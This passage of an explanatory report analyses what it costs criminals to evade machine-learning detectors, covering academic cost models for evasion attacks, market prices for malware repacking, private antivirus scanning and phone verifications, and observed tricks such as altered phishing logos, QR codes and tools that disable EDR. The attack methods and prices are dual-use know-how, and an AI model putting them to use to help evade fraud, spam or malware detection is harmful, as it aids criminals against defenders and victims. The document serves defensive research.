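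Distance also treats raising and lowering a feature as equally expensive, although a spammer can buy likes much more easily than he can make an account older, and it may allow inputs that could never exist. In the bot study, the minimal cost using only changes that could really be made to an account was up to 26 times the minimal cost without that restriction, and up to 486 times for the attack that required 75 per cent confidence. A defender who relied on distance would have greatly underestimated the cost of the attack.

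A weighted distance, which multiplies each change by its price, removes part of the problem. Kireev and colleagues use a more general version, in which each feature has its own cost function and the total is the sum:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′).

Summing the costs of individual features still doesn't account for features that are sold together. A spammer who buys an old Twitter account gets its age, likes and retweets for one price, but the formula adds a separate cost for each. The researchers treated features as independent for simplicity, so their figures may be too high for attackers who can buy a suitable identity ready-made.

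### A fixed budget or a required profit

Kireev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One has a budget ε and will use any evading input with c(x, x′) ≤ ε. The other wants a profit of at least τ, so he attacks only if

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where g is his gain from the input. If changing the input does not affect the gain, this is the same as giving him a separate budget of g(x) − τ for each input. A fraudster with a fixed budget of $10 will never buy the $20 card. One who wants a profit of $5 will buy it for a $200 transaction, which leaves him $180, but not for a $22 transaction, which leaves him $2.

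The researchers searched for cheap evasions by repeatedly picking the change that most affected the detector's score per dollar. Against a neural network for fraud detection, this search succeeded more often and at lower cost than a gradient-based attack adapted to the same prices. On average, its solutions cost 3 per cent more than the cheapest possible. The simpler method worked better, which lends a little support to the cheapest-path claim, although gradient-based attacks suit this kind of data less well than they suit images.

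The attack on that network earned $125 per successful transaction on average. On a set of home loan applications, the average was between $400,000 and $600,000. These profits are too high to take literally, because Kireev and colleagues counted the full amount of the transaction or loan as the gain. They didn't subtract what the fraudster loses when a bank reverses a payment or when he sells stolen goods at a discount. They call the scenarios behind their costs hypothetical. They took the price of the payment card from darknet markets, along with a price of $10 for a SIM card, but the $0.10 and $0.20 reflect their own judgement of the effort involved.

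They acknowledge that a defender would also have to estimate these figures, but point out that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough. A classifier that withstands someone who pays $5 for a change will also withstand someone who pays $20 for it. But the bound has to stay below the real price, which a new seller or a rented tool can quickly lower. Training also requires an assumption about the attacker's budget. When the researchers trained a classifier for a budget of $10 and attacked it with a budget of $1,000, the attacker made a high profit.

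The choice between the two kinds of attacker also affected the defence. For home loans, training a classifier against attackers with a fixed budget sometimes let profit-seeking attackers earn more than before. A classifier trained against profit-seeking attackers held up better against them, and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget. The measure of cost therefore matters even to a defender who doesn't try to predict what criminals will do, because it determines which inputs the training protects.

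In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to detectors that look for intrusions into networks of connected devices and keep learning as new traffic arrives. Changing any feature costs one unit, and the attacker's budget is a fraction of the number of features he can change. Under attack, the accuracy of two of the five detectors fell only from 99.3 to 98.5 per cent, while that of the worst fell from 98.6 to 93.3 per cent. Increasing the budget from 0.10 to 1.00 made no difference.

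That stability comes from the search. It changes one feature at a time, discards any change that does not immediately alter the detector's classification, and stops at the first that does. Every successful attack therefore consists of a single change, and the attacker never uses the rest of his budget. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the result does not prove resistance to stronger attacks that combine several changes. They did not check whether the altered traffic would still be valid or useful to an intruder. Their unit of cost, like those in the 2026 study of phishing detectors described earlier, has no monetary price. Such studies can compare the detectors they test, but they cannot show whether attacking any of them would be profitable.

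### Charging more for flagged queries

The search that Kireev and colleagues used needs thousands of answers from the target, but their formula leaves out the cost of getting them. A criminal who tested a bank's fraud detector this way would have to attempt thousands of transactions, and the bank would notice many of them.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put a price on this. Earlier researchers had counted every query equally. But a social media site lets its users post a great many harmless photos, while a photo that it flags as indecent can lead to the suspension of the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost as

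Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where every query costs c₀ and each query that the detector flags as malicious costs a further c_flagged.

Suppose that each query costs $0.001 (c₀) and each flagged query costs another $1 (c_flagged). An attack that needs 1,000 queries, 500 of which the detector flags, costs $501. An attack that needs 5,000 queries, 100 of which it flags, costs $105. The second attack uses five times as many queries but costs about a fifth as much, so ranking the attacks by query count makes the more expensive one look cheaper. With these query and flag counts, this happens whenever c_flagged is more than ten times c₀.

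The researchers examined attacks that see only the detector's verdict. On a standard image classifier, the detector would have flagged at least half the queries in every attack they tested. The Boundary Attack, one of the earliest methods, typically made 4,555 queries, and the detector would have flagged 3,843 of them.

Much of this waste comes from how the attacks search for the boundary between harmless and malicious inputs. If 1,000 small steps separate a forbidden image from a harmless one, the usual method is binary search, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range. It finds the boundary in about ten queries, roughly five of which are flagged. The attacker can instead start at the harmless image and move one step at a time until the detector flags something. This may take 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged.

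An attacker who accepts two flagged queries can take large steps first and then small ones, which needs at most about 63 queries in total. At the invented prices above, halving the range costs about $5.01, single steps up to $2.00, and the two-stage search up to about $2.06. If flagged queries were much more expensive, single steps would clearly be best.

By changing the attacks in this way, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. They also tried one attack, RayS, on a commercial detector of indecent images. The original version made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the new version made 311, of which 79 were flagged. Facebook's rules at the time stopped a user from posting for a day after seven violations. If the attacker abandons each account at that point, the original attack uses up 25 accounts and the new one 12.

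This calculation is an estimate, because the commercial detector charged the same for every query and had no accounts to suspend. A patient attacker could also wait a day and keep using the same account, at least until the penalties became harsher. The researchers made what they call an educated guess, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

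For RayS, the new version is cheaper at any figure in that range, but for some other attacks the cheaper version depends on where in the range the true figure lies. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack, typically needed 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged, to fool the standard image classifier. The new version reduced the flagged queries to about 611 but made more than 1.1 million queries in total. If a flagged query costs $1 and an ordinary one $0.001, the original costs about $955 and the new version about $1,745. If an ordinary query costs only $0.0001, the new version is cheaper, at about $724. The two cost the same when a flagged query is about 3,300 times as expensive as an ordinary one, but no attacker's accounts are available to show the actual ratio.

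The formula also assigns a query cost of zero to an attacker who prepares his input on a surrogate model without querying the target, however much he spent to build the surrogate. If he trains the surrogate on the target's answers, those queries count towards his cost, including flagged ones. The formula doesn't cover defences that look for suspicious sequences of harmless queries. Such defences could make an attack with a million small steps very conspicuous.

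### Computing time

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, add the time that an attack takes to compute. They measure the attacker's budget as

B = ‖x′ − x‖ₚ + θT,

where T is the computing time and θ is how much the attacker cares about time compared with the size of the change. An attacker with θ = 0 has unlimited computers and patience. One with θ = 2 gives time twice as much weight as size.

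"The Space of Adversarial Strategies" splits well-known gradient-based attacks into components and recombines them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. No attack was the best at every budget. To compare them, the paper records the lowest classifier accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget, then measures how far above this minimum each attack left the accuracy across the whole range of budgets.

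A ranking of attacks that ignores computing time can be misleading, depending on how one measures the size of the change to an image. On a set of handwritten digits, when size meant the number of pixels changed, including computing time changed the ranking substantially. When size meant the largest change to any pixel, the same attacks ranked well with or without it.

The study also shows that defining success too strictly can make a useful attack look useless. A common test measures how large a change an attack needs to bring a model's accuracy below 1 per cent. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and FAB, made accuracy drop steeply with hardly any change to the images but never got it below 1 per cent, so the test recorded the change they needed as infinite. Such an attack would still suit a spammer, who can throw away the inputs that fail. The last few per cent matter only to an attacker who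 needs almost every input to succeed.

Sheatsley and colleagues chose the values of θ themselves, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, rather than estimating them from attackers' behaviour. Adding seconds to the size of a change also produces a number that is hard to interpret, and an amount of money would be clearer. If a suitable computer rents for a hypothetical $2 an hour, a ten-second attack costs about half a cent. For most criminals that would be trivial next to the price of a web address or a lost account. Time can still matter when the attacker has to act quickly, for example to alter network traffic while it is being sent.

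### The whole system

All of these formulas assume that the attacker has already decided to attack the model. An attack tree also includes routes that bypass the model. The attacker's goal is at the top, with the possible routes below it and the steps of each route below that. To find the minimum cost, an analyst adds up the costs of the steps in each route and picks the cheapest route. The phisher in the earlier example could spend $10,000 on a surrogate attack, say $9,000 for the surrogate and $1,000 for a tool to alter his pages, or $200 on text messages. He needs only one route, so the minimum cost is $200.

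A tree of this kind comes closest to the cheapest-path claim, but its accuracy depends on the analyst's list of routes. An analyst who leaves out the text messages will overestimate the cost of attacking the system by a factor of 50. The minimum cost also doesn't reflect how often each route works, so analysts often calculate probabilities of success as well.

Yamaguchi (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, adapts the probability calculation to machine learning. For each way of creating an adversarial example, the analyst multiplies the error rate it causes in the model by a number between 0 and 1 for how often attackers would use it, given its difficulty. The fast gradient sign method should get a high number, because it comes ready-made in software libraries. A method for designing stickers that fool a road-sign classifier should get a lower one, because an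 attacker would have to build a working program from the researchers' experimental code.

Take a sticker method that fools the model 80 per cent of the time and has a difficulty value of 0.3, and a weaker one that succeeds half the time but has a value of 0.9. Their scores are 0.24 and 0.45, and the calculation uses the higher. It then multiplies this by the chance that each ordinary step succeeds. If the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of learning enough about the model and a 90 per cent chance of placing the stickers unnoticed, the whole attack scores

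0.45 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.081.

The numbers are invented, but they show how an easy method can matter more than a powerful one. If someone turned the powerful method into a simple program, its difficulty value might rise from 0.3 to 0.9, which would raise its own score to 0.72 and the score of the whole attack to about 0.13.

Yamaguchi expects analysts to take the probabilities of ordinary steps from past data such as annual crime reports, but the difficulty value has no such source. It is the only number in any of these models that represents expertise, though it doesn't show whether a method takes an afternoon or a year to learn.

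### Labour and evidence from attackers

The other models leave out labour, which matters more for small operations than for large ones. Suppose a programmer spends 40 hours, at $50 an hour, writing software that works out which likes and retweets to buy for a bot. For an attacker with 20 bots, this adds $100 per bot to the published average of $35.70, so the published figure leaves out most of his cost. For an attacker with 10,000 bots, it adds $0.20 per bot.

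Omitting labour also tends to favour complicated attacks over simple ones. A hand-drawn disguise and an optimised one may need equally expensive changes to a page, but the optimised one requires somebody who understands optimisation. A model that counts just the changes will rate the two equally, even though most criminals could afford only the hand-drawn one.

Some of the prices in these models are real. The bot study used the rates charged by online services, and Kireev and colleagues looked up the prices of cards and SIM cards on darknet markets. These prices show what an attacker could pay for a change, but not whether he would choose that change over another. Debenedetti and colleagues relied on the platforms' rules, which show when a site punishes an account but not how much the attacker minds losing it. None of the three teams fitted its model to records of what attackers had bought,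 tried or given up.

Allodi and colleagues compared the predictions of their model of the work-averse attacker with Symantec's records of successive attacks on the same kinds of machine. A similar test for a classifier would need a record of the inputs that one attacker tried in turn, with the cost of each change. The cost function would describe the attacker's choices well if, after a failure, he usually moved to the change with the next lowest cost. If he repeatedly passed over low-cost changes, the function would probably be missing a cost, and labour would be the first to check.

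## Prices and budgets in criminal markets

Criminals sell each other much of what they need to get past a detector, and many sellers advertise their prices. These prices can replace some of the guesses in the cost models, especially guesses about the price of a query and the cost of losing an account.

### Disguising a program

A repacking service puts a customer's malware inside a new file that antivirus products are less likely to recognise, without changing what the malware does. HeartCrypt, one of these services, opened in February 2024 and advertised a price of $20 a file on Telegram and underground forums, according to *Crypted Hearts* (2024) by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 itself counted more than 2,000 malicious programs that HeartCrypt had packed in eight months.

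If each of those files was a sale at the full price, the operator took in about $40,000, or $5,000 a month. Some of the files may have been his own tests, and Unit 42 cannot have seen every file he sold. Development took about seven months before the launch, so if the developer's time was worth, say, $2,000 a month, the fixed cost was $14,000. At $20 each, 700 sales would repay that in just under three months. A customer who pays the $20 avoids the cost of development.

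The attacker has to pay again when defenders learn to recognise the disguise. Unit 42 found byte patterns that HeartCrypt's files had in common, used them to find thousands of samples, and recovered the hidden malware from every packed file. Berlin of Sophos thought that shared patterns like these would expose most attempts to evade detectors at scale. He also expected such attacks to be blocked within hours, but HeartCrypt had been on sale for four months before Unit 42 first noticed it. That delay is only weak evidence against his prediction, because antivirus products may already have been blocking many of the individual files.

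HeartCrypt's developer also saved on research by copying. In April 2024, a security company described how another piece of malware detected when Microsoft's antivirus software was examining it in a simulated computer. HeartCrypt had the same feature 15 days later. Published attacks on machine-learning models might spread as fast if they were as easy to add to an existing product.

*Inside Shanya, a packer-as-a-service fueling modern attacks* (Sophos, 2025) describes a later service. A forum advertisement from late 2024, which it quotes, promised each customer a "(relatively) unique" version with its own encryption method, so a defender who could recognise one customer's files might not recognise another's. Sophos still found enough in common to write detection rules for the service. Several ransomware gangs have used Shanya, often to hide tools that disable security software. Sophos gives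 no price for it, so it is unclear how much more, if anything, customers pay for the variety.

The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* (2025) puts the price of such services at $15 to $1,000, without naming a source. It says the price depends on how many times the customer wants to test their malware, so the upper figure probably includes testing as well as repacking. HeartCrypt's $20 is near the bottom of the range.

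### The price of a query

Criminals who disguise malware want to know whether antivirus products still detect it. Free public websites will check a file with many of these products at once, but they share the file with the products' makers, who can then learn to detect it. Private scanning services sell the same check and promise not to share the file. One of them, AVCheck, ran the antivirus products in isolated environments so that they could not report back to their makers, according to the security newsletter Risky Business. The fee for a scan is the price of querying dozens of detectors once.

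The earliest prices come from the journalist Brian Krebs. In December 2009, Krebs on Security (2009) reported that one service charged $1 to check a file, or $40 a month. The following April, Krebs on Security (2010) reported that a rival, Scan4You, charged 15 cents to check a file against 30 antivirus products, or half a cent per product. Competition should lower the prices of information goods in this way, but two sellers are weak evidence of a trend.

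Scan4You became one of the largest services of its kind. The security company Trend Micro watched it from 2012 until it closed in 2017. The company's report, *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, gives the same price of 15 cents for a single scan and also lists a bulk rate of $30 a month for 100,000 scans. Anyone who scanned more than 200 files a month saved money by subscribing, and a customer who used the whole allowance paid 0.03 cents a scan.

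At that rate, the large numbers of queries in published attacks cost very little. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, typically needed 1,752 queries, which would cost 53 cents. Their redesigned version, with more than 1.1 million queries, would cost about $330. The redesign would also be pointless here, because it was meant to reduce the number of flagged queries, and a private scanner neither charges more for flagged files nor closes the customer's account. Both attacks were designed for images and would need changes to work on programs, so this comparison covers only the price of queries.

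The usual objection that an attack needs too many queries is therefore weak when criminals can run their own copy of the detector out of its maker's sight. It is much stronger against attacks on a bank's fraud detector or a social media site's filter, which run on the company's own computers. An antivirus product that normally gets part of its verdict from its maker's servers may also behave differently in isolation, so a file that passes the private test may still be blocked on the victim's computer.

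Scan4You's customers also ran a risk that the 15-cent price did not reflect. The service claimed to share nothing with antivirus companies, but Trend Micro could see when Scan4You users checked web addresses against its rating system. Trend Micro had been in close contact with the FBI about the case since 2014, so customers were sometimes giving evidence to an investigator when they ran these checks.

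### What a private test is worth

Criminals would probably have paid far more than 15 cents. *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018) describes a customer who used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from shops. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, which infected over 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in fraud losses. His software sent files to Scan4You automatically.

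Prosecutors pick the worst cases, and a victim's losses are usually much larger than the criminal's gains. But even a thousandth of the retailer's loss would have given the card thieves $292,000, enough to pay for more than 9,000 months of scanning. The price was low because scanning is cheap to supply, and it does not show how much the buyers valued the service.

Scan4You earned much less than its best customers. Trend Micro estimated from the number of scans and the advertised prices that the service could have made up to $15,000 a month in 2013, the equivalent of 500 subscriptions. Its income may later have doubled or tripled, but click fraud or bank fraud would still have made far more money. One of its two operators, Ruslans Bondars, was sentenced to 14 years in prison, a heavy penalty relative to the service's income.

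Such a service may exist partly because criminals first build it for themselves. Trend Micro thinks some scanning services began as a gang's internal tool, then opened to business associates, and finally to anyone who would pay. The two men behind Scan4You had also run banking malware and sold stolen card data. If they needed a scanner anyway, they could afford to sell access for less than it would cost a newcomer to build one.

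Police have closed two of the largest services, apparently with different results. After Scan4You went offline in May 2017, Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to the biggest remaining rival, but saw no considerable growth there. Most of the customers seemed to have stopped using such services. After police seized AVCheck on 27 May 2025, the security company eSentire saw criminals moving to several similar services. The evidence is weak in both cases, because Trend Micro could count only checks of web addresses, a small part of what a malware developer tests, and eSentire gives no numbers.

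Court records could supply better prices than advertisements do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025) says that investigators made undercover purchases from the sites seized alongside AVCheck, but does not give the prices. The filings do show who the customers were. The Record reports that the FBI linked one of the seized repacking services to the Ryuk ransomware gang and to at least 37 other investigations. Established gangs were using the same kind of cheap service as other criminals, although they could presumably afford better.

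### The price of a lost account

Debenedetti and colleagues had to guess the cost of a flagged query, which may lose the attacker his account. The price of a new account gives a rough estimate. Most platforms verify a new user by sending a code to a phone number, and sellers with banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports these fees from July 2024 to July 2025, using an index that tracks over 500 platforms. The full study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, appeared in *Science*.

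The average fee was $0.08 for a phone number in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. Prices also differ by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for a Meta verification, $0.10 for X or Instagram, and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

These fees give a price for the accounts an attacker would lose in the attack on a commercial image detector described earlier, before and after its redesign.

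| Fee used for each account | Original attack, 25 accounts | Redesigned attack, 12 accounts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08, Meta's worldwide average | $2.00 | $0.96 | $1.04 |
| $0.26, US average for all platforms | $6.50 | $3.12 | $3.38 |
| $4.93, Japanese average for all platforms | $123.25 | $59.16 | $64.09 |

At the lowest fee, the redesign saves the attacker about a dollar per attack, so he would have to repeat the attack many times to cover a day of a programmer's work. Because Facebook suspended a user after seven violations, a flagged query costs him about 1.1 cents. At the low end of Debenedetti and colleagues' guess, a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, which would put the cost of an ordinary query at about a thousandth of a cent.

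The Cambridge researchers bought phone verifications for fake US Facebook accounts. These worked 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another. If each attempt costs $0.26 and the seller keeps the money when it fails, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms block the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

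The index may also be a little low. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, it covers sellers whose prices and stock are freely available to software, and leaves out a relatively large seller that was more expensive and required a login. The average is weighted by each seller's stock of verifications rather than its sales, so a large stock of poor numbers that nobody wants would pull it down. The test purchases help check this because they show what buyers get for their money. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, calls the cost "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post, and that description is reasonable even if the true cost is several times higher.

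Attackers also pay more when a cheap account is not enough. Most readers will not notice if a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia. On WhatsApp and Telegram, however, other users can see an account's phone number and therefore its country, so an influence campaign needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15 per cent for WhatsApp and 12 per cent for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the increases to demand from influence campaigns, which is likely, but the listings do not identify the buyers.

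An established account is worth far more than a new one. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300 and promises "high trust" to customers who want to run advertisements from any country. If a platform closed a €300 account after seven flagged posts, each post would cost the attacker about €43, thousands of times as much as on a throwaway account. A platform that gives new accounts few privileges can therefore make attacks on its detector much more expensive without improving the detector.

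### Likes and comments at a new price

The bot study by Kulynych and colleagues calculated the cost of disguising an automated account from prices of $0.025 for a like and about $2 for a reply. Prices have since fallen, or at least cheaper sellers exist. The Cambridge index cites a study from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought 10,000 likes, 200 comments or 90,000 views. At those rates, a like cost €0.001 and a comment €0.05, roughly 1/25 and 1/40 of the older prices.

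The 200 likes that cost $5 in the earlier example would now cost about €0.20. The alternative, 40 retweets and one reply, cost $3 at the old prices and was the cheaper way to make the bot pass as human. It would now cost more than the likes unless the price of a retweet has fallen below about €0.004. A change in market prices can therefore change the cheapest way to evade a detector, even if the detector stays the same. However, the two sets of prices come from different services, and the newer set is for a typical social media post rather than Twitter specifically.

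These newer figures are more reliable than most because they come from researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO research centre in Riga, who buy fake engagement from commercial sellers to test how platforms respond. In the centre's 2024 experiment, X removed half of the fake accounts the centre had identified, while most platforms struggled to remove them. A buyer who needs lasting accounts on X should therefore expect to replace many of them, but can easily afford to at these prices.

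### Paying for machine-learning expertise

A small operation could repack 100 files for $2,000, scan them for $30 and verify 1,000 accounts for $100, for a total of $2,130. This total mixes prices from different years and leaves out wages, the malware itself and the cost of finding victims. The same money would pay a programmer for about 43 hours at $50 an hour, so a criminal developing their own attack on a machine-learning model would have to finish it in roughly a week to stay within that budget.

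None of the advertisements and investigations described here mentions a gradient-based attack, a surrogate model or a specialist in machine learning. HeartCrypt protects malware by encrypting it, burying it in meaningless instructions and checking whether someone is analysing it. Unit 42 remarks that even basic techniques can be hard to unravel when combined. The Cambridge researchers do mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI to hold conversations. Better conversation may help a bot pass as human, but it requires access to a language model, not knowledge of how to attack a detector.

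The way criminals test their malware resembles a research attack. eSentire describes criminals repacking malware, scanning it, and repeating both steps until few enough products detect it. This is trial and error against detectors that return only a verdict. HopSkipJump works under the same restriction, but it calculates the next input, while the criminal relies on his own judgement or on whatever the repacking software produces.

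The price of a scan helps to explain why the attacker doesn't pay for mathematical methods. At 0.03 cents a scan, cutting the number of queries from 1,000 to 100 saves him 27 cents. He may lack the time to change and test the file by hand, but simple software that keeps producing random variants would solve that problem just as well. Mathematical methods would be worth paying for if simple changes stopped working however often he tried them, or if he could no longer test in private.

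Sellers of disguises have more reason to invest than their customers do. If, as before, an attack based on a surrogate model costs $10,000 to develop and $1 a file to run, and works no better than HeartCrypt, it becomes cheaper than paying $20 a file once it is used on 527 files. Few customers are likely to need that many, but HeartCrypt packed about 250 files a month for all its customers together and would have reached that number in a little over two months. It would not have to explain the new disguise to its customers, who already judge these products by results. eSentire found one seller advertising that only one of 40 antivirus engines had detected his sample.

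Criminals in this market could therefore hire specialists without any advertisement showing it. A repacking service that hired one might sell more files at $20. A gang that hired one might keep the tool to itself, as some gangs apparently did at first with their private scanners, and the expense would then appear only in its payroll or internal messages.

Governments are even harder to observe. Anton Dek, who led the Cambridge study with Roozenbeek, says state actors often use their own infrastructure, though he suspects they still outsource some of the work to smaller sellers. A state could employ ten people to study a single detector without affecting prices on criminal forums.

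## What attackers do against detectors in use

Prices show what criminals can buy, but learning what they do against a detector requires examining the inputs it receives. Companies seldom publish records of these inputs, and most of the available records concern phishing, spam and ransomware.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Apruzzese and colleagues searched for adversarial examples in the log of the commercial phishing detector described earlier, which sends uncertain cases to human analysts. They limited the search to July 2022 and the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most often. The detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages that month and flagged 9,174 of them as uncertain.

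Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of the uncertain pages for possible adversarial examples. They stopped when they had found 100, after reviewing 4,600 pages, about half the total. The other 4,500 had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data. A company might have a new logo, for example, or keep changing the background of its login page, as Netflix does. If the unreviewed half was similar, it contained about 100 more candidates.

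The researchers then worked out what had confused the detector in each of the 100 pages.

| What the phisher did | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several overlapping forms or a grid of images | 10 |
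| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name.

Cropping, stretching, blurring and masking all make it harder for software to read the text in an image. Phishers have used such methods for decades, so they have already covered the fixed cost of learning them. Misspellings such as "Passwrd" also help, because a person can still understand them but a program searching for "password" may miss them.

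These tricks are easy to produce, but they may make a phishing page less convincing. For example, a bank's login page without the bank's logo probably deceives fewer customers. The study did not measure how many visitors typed in their passwords, so it cannot show whether the phishers chose the most profitable trick or just an easy one.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers were unlikely to have computed gradients, but said they could not be certain without asking the phishers. They reasoned partly that an attacker whose simple methods work would sensibly prefer them to more expensive ones. Because that is the cheapest-path claim itself, this part of their reasoning cannot serve as evidence for it. The remaining evidence is the appearance of the pages, where changes such as a deleted logo require no optimisation method.

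A sample of 100 also cannot rule out a small share of gradient-based pages. Even if the researchers could have recognised every such page and had found none, gradient-based pages could still have made up as much as about 3 per cent of the population sampled, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Spam and altered images on social media

The same paper describes how Facebook stops spam. A post has to get through four layers of defence, and the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last one.

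1. The first layer looks for signs that a program, rather than a person, is using the site.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third examines behaviour, such as how fast the account acts and whom it contacts.
4. The fourth examines the post itself for nudity, hate speech and other forbidden content.

This arrangement obstructs attacks that learn from repeated queries. The first layer blocks rapid automated attempts, and a spammer who is blocked can't tell which layer caught him. Facebook may delete the post, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait before acting, and it may respond differently to the same post another time. HopSkipJump and similar attacks need a clear verdict on every input. Buying more accounts, which cost only a few cents each, doesn't make the answers any clearer.

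The third layer works because most spammers have to post in bulk, which looks unlike normal use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post advertising fake sunglasses reaches 100 people, one reader in 10,000 buys a pair, and each sale earns $10. The post then earns 10 cents on average. Paying a worker $5 an hour to spend three minutes making each post look natural costs 25 cents, so the spammer loses 15 cents a post.

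Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a few spammers will imitate ordinary users anyway and that the third layer will miss them. They consider this tolerable because such attacks should be rare and the fourth layer may still catch the content. The account draws on inside knowledge, since one co-author worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, but it gives no figures for how many spammers each layer stops. The argument also depends on what imitation cost in 2022. If a language model can now make a post look natural for 2 cents, the careful spammer in the example earns 8 cents a post instead of losing money.

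Some advertisers do attack the image classifier. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched about four million social media images and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to evade detectors of explicit content. The noise and distortion were visible to anyone, but the pictures still appealed to customers. They fit the formal definition of an adversarial example and worked about as well as the examples in most research, though they were cruder.

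### Phishing since then

These studies are four and seven years old. The Slovak security company ESET (2026) reports more recent data, from detections by its products between December 2025 and May 2026. About 11 per cent of the phishing emails it detected contained a QR code. This came to about 100,000 emails a month, with the most in April.

A phisher can put a malicious address in a QR code, where a scanner that reads only text will not find it. The victim then opens the page on a phone, which may lack the protection of an office computer. ESET says some products that would block a malicious address in an ordinary link miss it in a QR code. Making the code costs practically nothing. In the earlier worked example, a phisher avoided the detector by sending text messages. QR codes have much the same effect but still let him use email.

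Kimsuky, a hacking group aligned with North Korea, has also used malicious QR codes, according to a January 2026 FBI alert cited in the report. A state-backed group could probably afford something more elaborate, so this fits the argument that attackers with high stakes will still use a simple method if it works as well.

ESET's scanner decodes QR codes and checks the addresses in them. Once most products do this, hiding addresses in QR codes should become less profitable. What phishers switch to then will be better evidence than the 11 per cent figure, which counts only emails that ESET caught and does not show how many people scanned a code or lost money.

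Attackers also avoid the scanner with ClickFix attacks, in which a fake error message or verification request persuades people to run a malicious command themselves. Detections of these attacks rose by 108 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). Criminals have since used the same trick on fake AI help pages, some hosted on the domains of well-known AI companies.

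Old methods also remain common. Attacks on two software flaws catalogued in 2017 made up about 9 per cent of the threats that ESET detected in emails in the first half of 2026. Allodi and colleagues found that an exploit stayed in use for about two years, but attackers are still exploiting these two flaws after nine. Security companies are better at recognising old attacks than new ones, so the 9 per cent may overstate how common these attacks are. Jiří Kropáč of ESET (2026) says that attackers are quickly adapting established techniques to new platforms rather than relying on entirely new techniques.

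Criminals have started to use AI inside malware, but not to attack detectors. PromptSpy, a piece of Android spyware, uses Google's Gemini model to work out how to operate the phone's menus so that it can keep running. ESET, which discovered PromptSpy, recorded exactly one detection after publishing its findings. ESET researcher Lukáš Štefanko points out that a criminal who uses a language model to write malware needs the model only once, while malware like PromptSpy needs it every time it runs and can fail when the model changes. Using a model to write malware therefore reduces a fixed cost, while using one to run it adds a marginal cost. Štefanko expects criminals to be more interested in tools that use AI to get past security software.

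### Switching the detector off

Before they encrypt a company's files, ransomware gangs often disable its endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that watches computers for malicious behaviour. In March 2026, ESET published a study of almost 90 tools that criminals were using to stop or blind this software. Of these, 54 exploit flaws in legitimate drivers, programs that have privileged access to the operating system. Another 15 are freely available programs, mostly made for removing malware, and seven are simple scripts. ESET found gangs of all sizes using these tools.

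Gangs could instead try to make the encrypting program itself undetectable, a kind of problem that much research on malware detectors studies. ESET gives several reasons why they rarely do. A program that rewrites many files quickly is conspicuous however well its code is disguised. Gangs also release new versions often and would have to disguise and test each one. A tool that disables the security software removes all its layers of protection at once and works with any version of the encrypting program.

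Suppose a gang releases 20 versions of its program a year and disguising and testing each one takes $300 of work. That costs $6,000 a year, and the detector may still catch the program when it starts encrypting. Advertised prices for tools that disable detectors range from hundreds to thousands of dollars, so a gang that pays $2,000 saves money and gets a more dependable result. Many gangs pay less, since 30 of the 54 driver-based tools build on already published code.

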